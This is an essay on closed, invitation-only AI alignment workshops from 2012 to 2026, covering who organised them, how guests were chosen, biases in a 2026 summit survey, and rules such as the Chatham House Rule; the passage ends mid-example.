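# Invitation-only AI alignment workshops and retreats, 2012–2026

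## What closed alignment workshops are and who has run them

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act according to human values and intentions. The hardest systems to align are those more capable than the people who build them. Such systems might pursue goals nobody chose and resist correction.

Since 2012, alignment researchers have held much of their discussion at closed workshops, research meetings that people can attend only by invitation or after a selective application. Workshops often use both routes. For example, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, described its *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, announced for September 2026, as invite-only but told interested researchers that they could apply.

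Closed meetings also take place outside alignment. Computer scientists have long met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a residential centre in Germany. The guide *Organizing a Workshop* (2014) gives advice for venues of this type, which it describes as small, focused and enclosed. Alignment researchers adopted the format when their subject had little standing in universities, and some have since expanded it to meetings of several hundred people.

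### The organisers

Five organisations recur in this history. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. At that point, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it gave up most of its public outreach to concentrate on technical research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops and ran a series of retreats for newcomers with MIRI.

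The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. CHAI holds an annual workshop, the tenth in June 2026. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, now runs the largest series of closed alignment meetings, called the Alignment Workshop. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organises events for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that aims to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has AI among its main concerns. CEA's best-known event is the EA Global conference, but it also runs smaller meetings for senior people.

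### Four kinds of meeting

A research workshop usually has 8 to 13 people, who work on open problems rather than listen to talks. MIRI opened each of its 2013 workshops with a day or two of tutorials on the chosen problems, and participants spent the remaining time trying to solve them. Most were graduate students, postdoctoral researchers or independent researchers. Among those with a doctorate, the most common field was mathematics.

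Introductory workshops bring newcomers into a research programme. MIRI's *Research Workshops*, a list of its meetings from 2013 to 2018, includes six of these between May and August 2015, each three days long, on decision theory and two other topics from its technical agenda. Each had 9 to 11 participants, including the same four MIRI researchers, so only five to seven were guests. The retreats that MIRI and CFAR ran together were looser. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes four days of talks, classes, walks and evening games in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast. The material was part rationality training and part discussion of AI risk, which covered forecasting, rival accounts of where the technical problems lie, and possible research paths. The organisers looked for guests in communities whose style of thinking they thought suited the problem,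 such as functional programmers.

Large meetings have 80 to 300 or more people and consist of talks and conversations. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop* in December 2025 combined expert presentations with breakout discussions and scheduled, private one-on-one conversations. CHAI's annual workshop is also this large, but its organisers house everyone together at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, and describe the setting as retreat-style.

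The leaders' summit is for people who run organisations or make grants, as well as for researchers. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* aimed to gather professionals working, directly or through grantmaking, on existential risks. These are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, a broader subject than alignment. The organisers wanted conversations that would change participants' minds or plans, and they scheduled sessions near the end for making specific plans.

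Some meetings fall between these kinds. In April 2024 FAR.AI, an organiser of large meetings, held one in Berkeley that was closer to a research workshop. It was for scientists who had independently arrived at similar ideas about quantitative safety guarantees, and it led to a joint position paper.

### From four people to three hundred

A forerunner of MIRI's workshops took place in March 2010, when Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Stuart Armstrong, Gary Drescher and Anna Salamon met to discuss decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. About a dozen others attended parts of the meeting, which led to a mailing list. According to MIRI, much of the later progress on decision theory came from that list, mostly from people outside the institute.

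The numbered series began with a week-long workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012. MIRI named four participants: Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. MIRI regarded the week as an experiment, and decided to hold five more workshops in 2013 because of a result in mathematical logic. The first of these, in April, lasted three weeks, and the other four lasted a week each. Twelve people took part in April, though only five stayed throughout, and they tackled as many problems as they could. MIRI wanted to find out quickly which problems were tractable and which people were likely to contribute.

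The meetings then got shorter. They usually lasted three days in 2015 and 2016, and by 2017 and 2018 MIRI was holding weekend workshops. The last one on its list was a gathering of research interns from MIRI and CHAI in July 2018. The Bodega Bay retreats continued until early 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and as of 2023 MIRI had no plans to resume them.

AI companies first became involved as organisers in February 2023. According to Richard Ngo's *Alignment Workshop talks*, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University arranged a two-day meeting in San Francisco for 80 machine-learning researchers. FAR.AI hosted the second meeting, the *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, in New Orleans that December. Six more had followed by July 2026. FAR.AI has held most of them alongside major machine-learning conferences, when many of the people it wants to attend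 are already in town.

The table gives selected meetings and does not cover every event in any series.

| Date | Meeting | Kind | Host | Length | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | 1st Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection | Research workshop | MIRI | One week | 4 |
| 3–24 April 2013 | 2nd Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection | Research workshop | MIRI | Three weeks | 12 |
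| 4–6 May 2015 | 1st Introductory Workshop on Logical Decision Theory | Introductory workshop | MIRI | Three days | 9 |
| Late 2019 to early 2020 | Last AI Risk for Computer Scientists retreats | Introductory retreat | MIRI and CFAR | Four days each | – |
| Early 2023 | Summit on Existential Security | Leaders' summit | CEA | Residential | About 160 planned |
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco Alignment Workshop | Large meeting | Researchers from AI companies and universities | Two days | 80 |
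| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans Alignment Workshop | Large meeting | FAR.AI | Two days | 149 |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego Alignment Workshop | Large meeting | FAR.AI | Two days | Over 300 |
| 4–7 June 2026 | 10th annual CHAI workshop | Large meeting | CHAI | Four days | About 250 planned |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul Alignment Workshop | Large meeting | FAR.AI | One day | Nearly 200 |

The Seoul event was the eighth Alignment Workshop. In mid-November 2026, FAR.AI's *Alignment Workshop* page listed no ninth, past or planned. FAR.AI had also planned a workshop for academics in Cambridge on 28 September 2026, co-hosted with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, but it was separate from this series.

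Several people took part in both the early and the recent workshops. Christiano, one of the four in November 2012, gave a talk at the *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* in 2023. So did Jan Leike, who had taken part in MIRI's Oxford workshop in November 2013 while at the University of Freiburg. Owain Evans was a guest at one of the introductory workshops in 2015 and spoke in Seoul in 2026.

### Why organisers close the door

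Organisers have rarely set out their reasons in one place, but several come up again and again.

Some organisers have concluded that small groups work better. After the crowded April of 2013, MIRI chose to make further workshops smaller and more tightly focused. AI Safety at UCLA, a student group, ran a weekend workshop on open problems in theoretical alignment. Its *We ran an alignment workshop* recommends that other universities hold such workshops with fewer than 15 people. CEA tried a larger group, choosing a size of 160 for its summit to test whether the benefits people reported from its earlier retreats would survive at about three times the size. The summit would still be a tenth the size of EA Global, and everyone would stay on site, which the organisers thought would leave room for group sessions on hard questions.

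Organisers also close workshops to encourage candour, and their rules tend to reflect this. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) adopted the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. FAR.AI made its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* off the record by default, so nobody could report a remark without the speaker's agreement. Such rules are presumably meant to make it less risky for an employee to voice doubts about an AI company's plans, or for a professor to share a half-formed idea.

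The same pressure has led meetings that began with looser rules to tighten them. In *The Curve Bends You* (October 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that The Curve, a conference for AI researchers and people from Washington politics, had switched to the Chatham House Rule by default in its third year. He attributed the change to AI having become serious business in both Washington and San Francisco.

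Places are also scarce. MIRI received 227 genuine applications between June and the end of 2013, and 23 of those applicants attended a workshop that year. MIRI and CFAR paid for food, lodging and travel from anywhere in the world at the Bodega Bay retreats, so every extra guest cost them money. Places are scarce at the large meetings too. Kyungeun Lim writes in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that roughly 15% of the applicants from one AI safety fellowship were invited to FAR.AI's London workshop in March 2026.

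Some organisers held these events because they saw nowhere else for the work to happen. Until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", as David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, puts it in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. MIRI therefore intended its workshops to build a field as well as solve problems. It hoped to find researchers it could hire and to introduce new people to its open problems. The students at UCLA found "surprisingly few structured opportunities" to work on theoretical alignment. CEA wanted its summit to take up questions that no research group fully owned, because they were new, cut across several subjects or were not purely academic.

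The last reason is worry about spreading dangerous ideas, which people in the field call information hazards. In July 2013, just after one of MIRI's workshops, people close to the institute discussed on a public forum whether it should publish one of the results. They said MIRI had held a similar debate over its result from the previous November, which it did release. They denied that the new result was close to a recipe for a working AI. Their argument for waiting was that nobody can take back a publication, so pausing to think first does little harm. Others worried that such caution meant MIRI was overrating its own work. MIRI later kept its research private by default for some years.

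### The objection from outside the room

A basic objection to all these reasons is that if researchers exchange their best ideas in closed rooms, what people know comes to depend on whom they know. Transformer, an online publication about AI, makes this case at length. To show how people come to rely on those they already know, it gives the example of Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had worked at MIRI in 2013. Altair had been vetting applicants for a new team and found it "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knew, since he had to check every stranger from scratch.

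Transformer argues that many such choices add up. Funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, a small set of ideas comes to dominate, and the group may mistake its own agreement for truth. Publication would let outsiders catch up, but people who can already reach their audience in person have little incentive to publish. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

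Insiders have made the same complaint. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by FAR.AI, insularity was among the most common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes, though the participants reached no consensus. CEA considered the problem when it drew up its guest list for 2023. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and the organisers also asked roughly 25 people to recommend others whom the rest of the community might not know. One reason was that people with weaker ties to the core of the community had often benefited most from earlier events of this type.

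## Choosing whom to invite

Besides CEA's mix of a committee and outside recommendations, other organisers have chosen guests through their own contacts, open applications, past attendance, or a hunch about what kind of thinker the subject needs. Each method reaches some people easily and misses others, which affects both the work done at the meeting and how much one should infer from the attendees' opinions.

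### Direct invitations and open calls

In March 2013 MIRI named eight people who would join the four participants of its first workshop for part of April. It did not explain how it had found them, but it had probably approached them itself, since it published the names without inviting applications. At least one of them, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, had taken part in the 2010 decision theory meeting. Nine of the 12 participants gave a university affiliation, and seven of those nine were at Berkeley, Stanford or Oxford.

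Direct invitation suits a long workshop on a hard problem, where one badly chosen guest can waste everyone's week, because the organiser already knows how the guests think. But equally able people who haven't met anyone in the organiser's circle never learn that they could have asked for a place.

By July, MIRI was publishing an open call alongside its guest list. It named eight confirmed participants and encouraged anyone with a strong mathematics background to apply. It wanted applications even from people who could not make the dates, so that it could tell them about later workshops long before announcing them publicly. MIRI repeated the call before its December workshop, alongside a list of 13 names.

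The names listed in both notices match the final rosters exactly. Unless MIRI kept adding names to the notices as it confirmed them, nobody who answered either notice got into the workshop it advertised, even though MIRI had said it was not too late to apply. Applying was still worthwhile, since about one in ten applicants attended some workshop that year. The calls were probably most useful to MIRI as a source of candidates for later meetings.

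The December group also included people from more universities than the April one. Each group had nine people from universities, representing five universities in April and eight in December. This is consistent with applications having widened MIRI's reach, although MIRI did not say which guests had applied. An open call still reaches only people who follow the organiser's announcements, and requiring strong mathematics could put off philosophers or experimental researchers who could contribute.

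### Veterans and newcomers

MIRI's seventh workshop, in May 2014, was open only to people who had attended earlier ones (MIRI, 2014). The nine participants worked on decision theory and on "tiling agents", AI systems that can build successors and have good reason to trust them. MIRI told everyone else to apply for a future workshop.

According to the names MIRI published, 35 people had attended the first six workshops. All four participants from November 2012 returned in May 2014, but only five of the 31 people who had joined after them did. Some of the other 26 may have declined an invitation, but the core of the group had barely changed in 18 months.

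A workshop for veterans makes sense when a problem takes days to explain, and MIRI could presumably shorten its opening tutorials for this group. But nobody in the room was new to the ideas, and newcomers are often the people who ask why an assumption is there.

At the other extreme, most guests at MIRI's introductory workshops of 2015 were newcomers. MIRI meant the workshops to bring together researchers with different backgrounds to discuss open problems in one part of its technical agenda and start projects there. Of the 40 guests at the six workshops, not counting MIRI's own researchers, 35 had never appeared on one of its rosters. All five guests at the first workshop were new, and each of the other five workshops had six newcomers and one person who had been to a workshop in 2013. This mix may be a coincidence, but it is sensible, because a returning guest can tell newcomers things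 that the hosts have stopped noticing.

Twenty-six of the 40 gave a university affiliation. The others included people from Google, Ericsson, the Israel Defense Forces and a Canadian physics institute. But MIRI had chosen all the topics in advance from its own agenda. A researcher who thought that agenda was mistaken had little reason to give up three days for it, so the guests probably differed more in background than in their views on what was worth working on.

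### Recruiting for a style of thinking

MIRI sought functional programmers for its AI Risk for Computer Scientists retreats. These programmers write software as combinations of mathematical functions and try to avoid hidden changes of state. After people applied, the organisers talked with them about their interests and availability.

MIRI did not say why it thought this community's style of thinking suited the problem. One possible reason is that functional programming is close to type theory and automated proof, the subject of a MIRI workshop in April 2016. A programmer who is used to asking whether code is guaranteed to behave correctly may find it natural to ask how future AI systems will behave.

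The approach can reach talented people who have published nothing on AI and know nobody in the field, and because MIRI also paid for travel, they did not need a grant or an employer's support. The weakness of the approach is that it depends on the organisers' understanding of the problem. Functional programmers are a good choice if alignment is mostly a matter of precise reasoning about programs, but the organisers needed other people if it is mostly about running experiments on large neural networks or about how companies behave under competition. Guests chosen because they think like their hosts are also less likely to point out that the organisers have misunderstood the problem.

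### Asking to be considered

Anyone can express interest in FAR.AI's events by filling in its *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which covers the Alignment Workshops, a seminar and smaller specialised meetings. FAR.AI tells people not to expect a reply, but it may contact those whose background and interests it thinks fit a coming event.

Most of the form concerns the respondent's work. Respondents give their position and organisation, or may write "Independent" if they have none. They choose one category for what they do and say whether they currently do AI safety research. They also summarise their experience and their interest in alignment, and describe their main research areas in one to three sentences. A link to a Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's publications and citations, is "highly preferred". FAR.AI requests a LinkedIn page or personal website only if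 the respondent has one.

On the form, FAR.AI also asks which questions the person most hopes to answer or make progress on at its events, what they need to advance their safety research, and what they are looking for. It asks for permission to share their details with partner organisations, so the form helps FAR.AI build a directory of the field as well as choose guests. For the London workshop in March 2026, Lim also had to say who she wanted to meet.

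Lim applied while on the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a programme for people entering AI safety research. She estimated that 15% of the fellows who applied were invited, and she knew of about four who got in. If there were only those four, about 27 fellows had applied, and one or two more invitations would have changed the percentage noticeably. The estimate also does not cover the workshop's other applicants. By Lim's account, the fellowship takes fewer than 1% of its applicants, so FAR.AI was choosing among people whom another organisation had already selected. Its rate for unknown applicants could be lower, and its rate for established professors is probably much higher.

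Unlike direct invitation, an expression of interest lets people put themselves forward without knowing an organiser. It also gives organisers information they can use to match guests with each other. It favours people who have publications and can explain clearly what they want, and puts engineers whose best work is inside a company and policy specialists who do not write papers at a disadvantage. The most senior researchers may not bother with a form, and sceptics may not either, because they have no particular interest in alignment to describe. Organisers who want either group will have to write to them directly.

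Not replying saves staff time, but people can't tell whether FAR.AI has turned them down, has not yet read the form or is keeping it for a later event. For the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, FAR.AI instead took applications and reviewed them as they arrived. This gives people an earlier answer, but it can favour those who hear about a meeting first, who tend to be people with contacts.

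### Counting MIRI's rosters

Readers can use MIRI's published rosters to check the results of some of these methods. However, the redesigned version of MIRI's workshop list mistakenly repeats July's eight names under April 2013 and November 2017's ten names under April 2017, and it omits an August 2016 workshop. An older copy includes the August workshop and lists different names for both April workshops. Its 12 names for April 2013 match the announcement from March 2013.

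The table is based on the older copy. It counts people by the affiliation MIRI printed beside their names. First-time attendees are those who are not on any earlier roster.

| Workshop | People | University | MIRI | Other or none given | First-time attenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| December 2013 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| May 2014 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 12–14 August 2016 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
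| November 2016 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| March 2017 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Between December 2013 and November 2016, the number of people from universities fell from nine to four, while the number from MIRI rose from one to six. Part of this change came from MIRI hiring its own guests rather than inviting fewer outsiders. Of the six people listed under MIRI in November 2016, five were listed under a university when they first appeared on a roster. Andrew Critch, Benya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor were among the new guests of April 2013, and Scott Garrabrant came to the first introductory workshop from UCLA.

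An organiser hoping to recruit would count that as a success. But it did nothing to bring in new people, which the last column shows better than the affiliations do. Nearly half the participants were new in December 2013, while the only newcomer in November 2016 was Alex Zhu of MIT.

The decline was not steady. Four months later, in March 2017, MIRI held a workshop for people with technical backgrounds who had not worked with it extensively, and seven of the 11 participants were new. At a machine-learning workshop the following weekend, 12 of 17 were new. MIRI seems to have been running two kinds of meeting at this time, one where familiar people continued the theoretical work and one where newcomers learned about it, so either the November or the March roster alone would give a misleading picture of how open it was.

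The listed affiliations are also imprecise. MIRI listed Critch under Berkeley for July 2013, although it had said in its announcement that Critch had finished a doctorate there and was working at CFAR. For May 2014, MIRI listed LaVictoire under the University of Wisconsin in the announcement and under Quixey, a company, in the later list. Either case would change a count by one.

First-time attendees are even harder to count, because MIRI published participants' institutions but not their names for four workshops in May and June 2016. This probably explains why Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is on no roster before August 2016, even though MIRI described everyone at that month's workshop as a veteran. Some of the people counted as newcomers in 2016 and 2017 may also have attended one of those four workshops, so the figures for those years are upper limits.

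### The 2026 summit survey

A group's average opinion depends on who attends, as at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the successor to CEA's 2023 leaders' summit. At a mathematics workshop, a narrow guest list may cause the group to miss a good idea, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

CEA surveyed the guests in February 2026, before the event, and 59 agreed to let it publish their answers. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was higher, at 34%, because nine people answered 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the middle half lay between 14% and 50%.

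CEA also asked respondents by what year they saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the work better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone, since they expected robots to take longer.

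Guests then rated whether various problems deserved more or less effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the guests leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2), which was odd for such an audience. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

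These figures include only people who were invited, accepted, completed the survey and agreed to publication. Each step could have removed people with particular views. CEA acknowledged the bias from the last step, and warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it deserves attention. In 2023 the committee chose guests partly for how helpful they might be to other guests, and CEA said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. That is a reasonable way to plan conversations, but it does not produce a representative sample of expert opinion.

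### The dispute over the guests

When CEA published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described the respondents as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. A commenter named Jan objected that CEA had selected heavily for people who shared the outlook of effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this group accounted for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

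Jan also thought the organisers had primed their guests. Before the summit, attendees could read memos by other participants, and the organisers recommended some of the memos. Several widely read ones, by prominent community members, argued for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. CEA then polled the guests and reported strong support for this. Jan saw this as an echo chamber, in which prominent people's opinions were reported back to them as the field's consensus.

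The AI Events Program Lead at CEA, posting as OllieBase, replied that the description of the guests was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought Jan was overstating the influence of the memos. CEA recommended some memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of those it had recommended then ranked below others. The organiser said that many guests had probably thought about these questions beforehand and that many had probably answered before reading the memos, but conceded that some had answered afterwards and did not have full data on the order.

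This reply is stronger on priming than on selection. Guests voted for the popular memos, so CEA did not impose them, but if the guests came from one cluster, their votes would reflect that cluster's taste. Priming is also a bigger worry for some questions than others. Someone who has worked on existential risk for years is unlikely to change their estimate of extinction risk because of one memo, but might well rate a cause more highly after reading three good arguments for funding it. CEA could test for priming by comparing answers given before the memos went up with those given later.

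Jan had a simpler explanation for the lack of enthusiasm for work on misaligned AI. Some guests may have assumed that every budget could grow, while others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one cause meant less for another. If so, a slightly negative score might just mean that misalignment already received a large share.

Richard Ngo, who had written about the first Alignment Workshop, raised a different objection. He listed five groups that don't fit well under the label of effective altruism and its hubs: people around MIRI, advocates of pausing AI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study safety as a social or multi-agent problem, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. But Ngo was more worried about the word "leaders" than about the balance of groups. He thought that only a few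 people in each group shaped its ideas, and that a gathering as large as the summit mixed their answers with those of many others.

Ngo therefore proposed asking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for the MIRI group, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, for academic machine learning. He did not know who had been invited, but expected the summit to do moderately well on this test.

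The two objections have different remedies. If Jan is right, CEA should invite more people from outside its usual circle, or stop presenting the results as the view of a field. But a larger and more varied summit would make Ngo's problem worse, since the few people he wanted to hear from would be a smaller share of the attendees. Publishing a dozen named opinions side by side, without an average, would address his concern better.

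CEA had faced similar criticism years earlier over a survey at its EA Leaders Forum. Staff had compiled a long list of possible guests, with some outside suggestions. Three staff members then voted on each name, and the organiser made the final choice. One critic noted that about half the respondents' organisations were in London and 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that few worked on global poverty. CEA's executive director agreed that the staff's own networks had probably biased the list. The director said it would be fairer to describe the guests as people whom CEA staff thought it useful to bring together, a description that would also have suited the 2026 results.

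### What people outside the guest list say

One way to judge the summit's figures is to compare them with surveys whose respondents were not chosen by an event organiser. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports on a survey sent to people based on where they worked, including all of MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI. Respondents answered two questions about the risk to humanity's future, one about the danger of doing too little technical safety research and one about AI misalignment more generally. The median answers were 20% and 30% respectively, compared with the summit's 25%.

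So CEA's choice of individuals probably did not create the high estimate by itself. Sampling by workplace removes the organiser's preferences, but this survey still relied heavily on people who had chosen to work on AI safety, and few people do so if they think the danger is negligible.

Opinion varies much more widely outside that community. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and people with strong forecasting records. One commenter on the summit survey calculated that the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered zero. The summit's published results include no answer below 5%. The summit's question was broader, since it covered permanent disempowerment and causes other than AI, and at least one respondent put extinction alone below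 10%. But the broader wording can hardly explain why nobody gave a very low answer.

Dates for AGI show a similar gap. In autumn 2023, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when full automation would have a 50% chance of happening, and by the same commenter's reading of the results, the middle half of their answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. At the summit, the middle half of dates for AGI fell between 2031 and 2036.

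Selection cannot explain all of this difference. AI advanced quickly in the two years or so between the surveys, and automating everything is a harder target than automating 90% of jobs. Definitions also vary between surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which leaves out jobs such as plumbing and waiting tables. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Still, the researchers in the 2023 survey qualified by publishing papers on AI of any kind, whereas the summit's guests worked on existential risk. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is a century away seldom choose that work.

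### A worked illustration of over-invitation

An invented example shows the arithmetic of selection. Suppose a field has 100 researchers. Thirty belong to a close-knit cluster and each estimate the risk of catastrophe at 40%, while the other 70 each estimate it at 10%. The mean estimate for the whole field is 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19%.

An organiser from the cluster now invites 20 people to a workshop, 15 from the cluster and five from outside it. Their mean estimate is (15 × 40% + 5 × 10%) / 20 = 32.5%. The reported risk is 13.5 percentage points higher than the field's, even though nobody has changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

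The error is the cluster's excess share of the guests multiplied by the difference in opinion between the two groups, or (0.75 − 0.30) × (40 − 10) = 13.5 points. If the groups had agreed, inviting too many people from one of them would have made no difference. A bigger workshop with the same proportions would have the same error, though its larger number of respondents might make the result look more reliable.

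The median also depends on who is invited, even though people often report it to reduce the influence of extreme answers. It is 10% in the invented field, where most researchers are outside the cluster, but 40% at the workshop. The median jumps when the cluster becomes a majority.

If the organiser knows the true size of each group, weighting can correct the mean. Counting the cluster's answers as 30% of the total and the outsiders' as 70% brings it back to 19%. This works only if the outsiders who came resemble those who stayed away. Suppose the five who accepted were unusually worried for outsiders and answered 20%, while the average for all 70 was still 10%. The weighted result would then be 0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 20 = 26%, seven points too high. No weighting can recover the views of a group that sent nobody. The real field of AI safety has no agreed list of groups, let alone their sizes,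 so Jan's 30% remains a guess.

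## Setting the rule on what may be repeated

Before guests speak freely, they want to know who might later hear what they said. Organisers of alignment meetings have used several rules for this. All of them forbid publicly naming the speaker of a remark without permission, but they differ on whether guests may say who attended and whether researchers may use ideas they hear there.

### The Chatham House Rule

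The best-known rule comes from Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, which formally adopted it in 1927, according to Chatham House's *Our history*. The current text, on its website, reads, "When a meeting, or part thereof, is held under the Chatham House Rule ..."

Under the Chatham House Rule, guests may quote what they heard, even on social media, as long as they never identify the speaker or any other participant. They also have to keep the attendance list to themselves. The Institute of Directors, a British business association, explains this in *What does the Chatham House Rule actually mean*, correcting the belief people often have that nothing may leave the room.

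The rule used to be stricter. In the wording given by Chatham House (2001), participants could not mention that they had received the information at one of the institute's meetings. Citizendium's *Chatham House Rule*, an online encyclopaedia article, lists revisions in 1992 and 2002, so the institute probably dropped this clause in 2002. A participant may now say "I heard this at a workshop last month", which matters to researchers who want to acknowledge that an idea came from a workshop.

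Chatham House uses the Rule at only a small proportion of its own meetings. Its *Code of conduct* reserves the Rule for meetings where people might hold back because of a perceived allegiance, for example to an employer or a government. A safety researcher at an AI company fits that description fairly well. The institute also advises organisers to put the agreement in writing and to read the Rule out in full or send it to everyone beforehand, since some participants will not know it. HAIST, a student group at Harvard, explained the Rule in everyday language on the information page for its *AI Policy Workshop*.

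*The Chatham House Rule Should be the Exception* (Dutton, 2018) argues for leaving meetings open and protecting particular remarks when someone asks. Dutton says this produces more accurate reports and lets speakers get credit for what they said. But a junior employee who asks for confidentiality in front of colleagues reveals that the next remark is sensitive, and a rule that covers everyone spares people from having to ask.

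The Rule also protects people less well in a small group. In *Privacy and Knowledge Production across Contexts*, Frischmann, Haenschen and Waldman report that Keith Burnett, the communications director at Chatham House, told them participants should avoid anything that identifies a speaker "directly or indirectly". At a research workshop of ten people, each known for one line of work, an idea alone may identify the person who proposed it. MIRI published the names of most of its participants, which would have made guessing easier.

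### CHAI's rule and FAR.AI's rule

At its June 2023 workshop, CHAI used its own, looser rule. The attendee list was not secret, and guests could discuss whom they had met. According to CHAI's *7th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2023), they could also use what they heard, but needed explicit permission to attribute it to anyone. By 2026 CHAI had switched to the Chatham House Rule. Read strictly, the new rule barred guests from saying whom they had met, although CHAI may simply have wanted a name that everyone recognised.

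Hiding the guest list and hiding who said what are separate decisions. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) considered both for meetings between researchers from countries such as the United States and China. They recommended hiding who said what, partly because a good proposal can become controversial once people know where it came from. They were less sure about hiding the guest list, which lowers the political risk of attending but prevents participants from gaining credibility by being seen to work on safety. As a compromise, they suggested publishing some names and stating that others were left out.

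FAR.AI's rule for Seoul in July 2026 was much longer. All interactions at the venue and all messages on event platforms were off the record by default. A participant could waive this by explicitly agreeing that someone could report on a conversation, either on the record or "on background", which in journalism usually means using the information without naming the source. Speakers in the plenary room could also go on the record, and the organisers told the audience when they did. FAR.AI had used the same policy in March at the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026).

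The policy also required journalists to wear press badges and keep a press label on their profiles in the event platforms. Only registered press and the organisers could conduct interviews for publication or write articles about the event for news and professional media. Anyone who broke the policy could be removed or barred from later events.

The table compares the three rules on the questions a guest is most likely to have.

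| Question | Chatham House Rule | CHAI, 2023 | FAR.AI, Seoul, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I use an idea I heard? | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| May I name the speaker? | No | With explicit permission | With explicit confirmation, or if the speaker went on the record in the plenary room |
| May I say who attended? | No | Yes | Not stated, though publishing photos of attendees requires their consent |
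| May I record? | Not stated | Not stated | Press may record on-the-record sessions, or others if all participants consent; not stated for other guests |
| May I write about the meeting? | Yes, without identifying anyone | Yes, without attributing remarks | News articles only by registered press and organisers; not stated for blogs or research papers |

The most important gap is in the first row. FAR.AI's waiver covers conversations that someone wants to have "reported on", which sounds like journalism. But Chatham House defines "off the record" to mean that nobody may use the information for publication, and a research paper is a publication. A guest in Seoul who knew that definition could reasonably have concluded that they needed permission to write a paper building on an idea they heard there. Another guest who read the clauses about badges and interviews could just as reasonably have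 concluded that the policy did not cover papers.

Lim's public account of the London workshop illustrates the uncertainty. She wrote that she had asked many researchers why people study a model's activations (the signals inside it as it processes an input) more often than its weights (the numbers fixed during training). She reported that some clearly preferred activations and others saw drawbacks in both, but she named none of them. The Chatham House Rule would allow her post, but FAR.AI's policy, read strictly, required clear consent from each person whose views she described. She may have had that consent, but it seems more likely that she, like many guests, took the policy to be about names and news stories.

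One way to avoid this confusion is to write separate rules for researchers and journalists. Under the AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024), participants could use what they learned unless the organisers specified otherwise, but were asked to be discreet with sensitive details. Some sessions followed the Chatham House Rule and others were recorded for the public. The organisers planned to show each session's rule on a slide and have the moderator say it aloud. A separate paragraph for journalists put the whole event off the record and defined this as a ban on quoting any attendee in public reporting.

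### An unpublished lemma

Suppose a mathematician at a workshop is stuck on a paper. Over coffee, another guest tells her an unpublished lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) that fills the gap in her proof.

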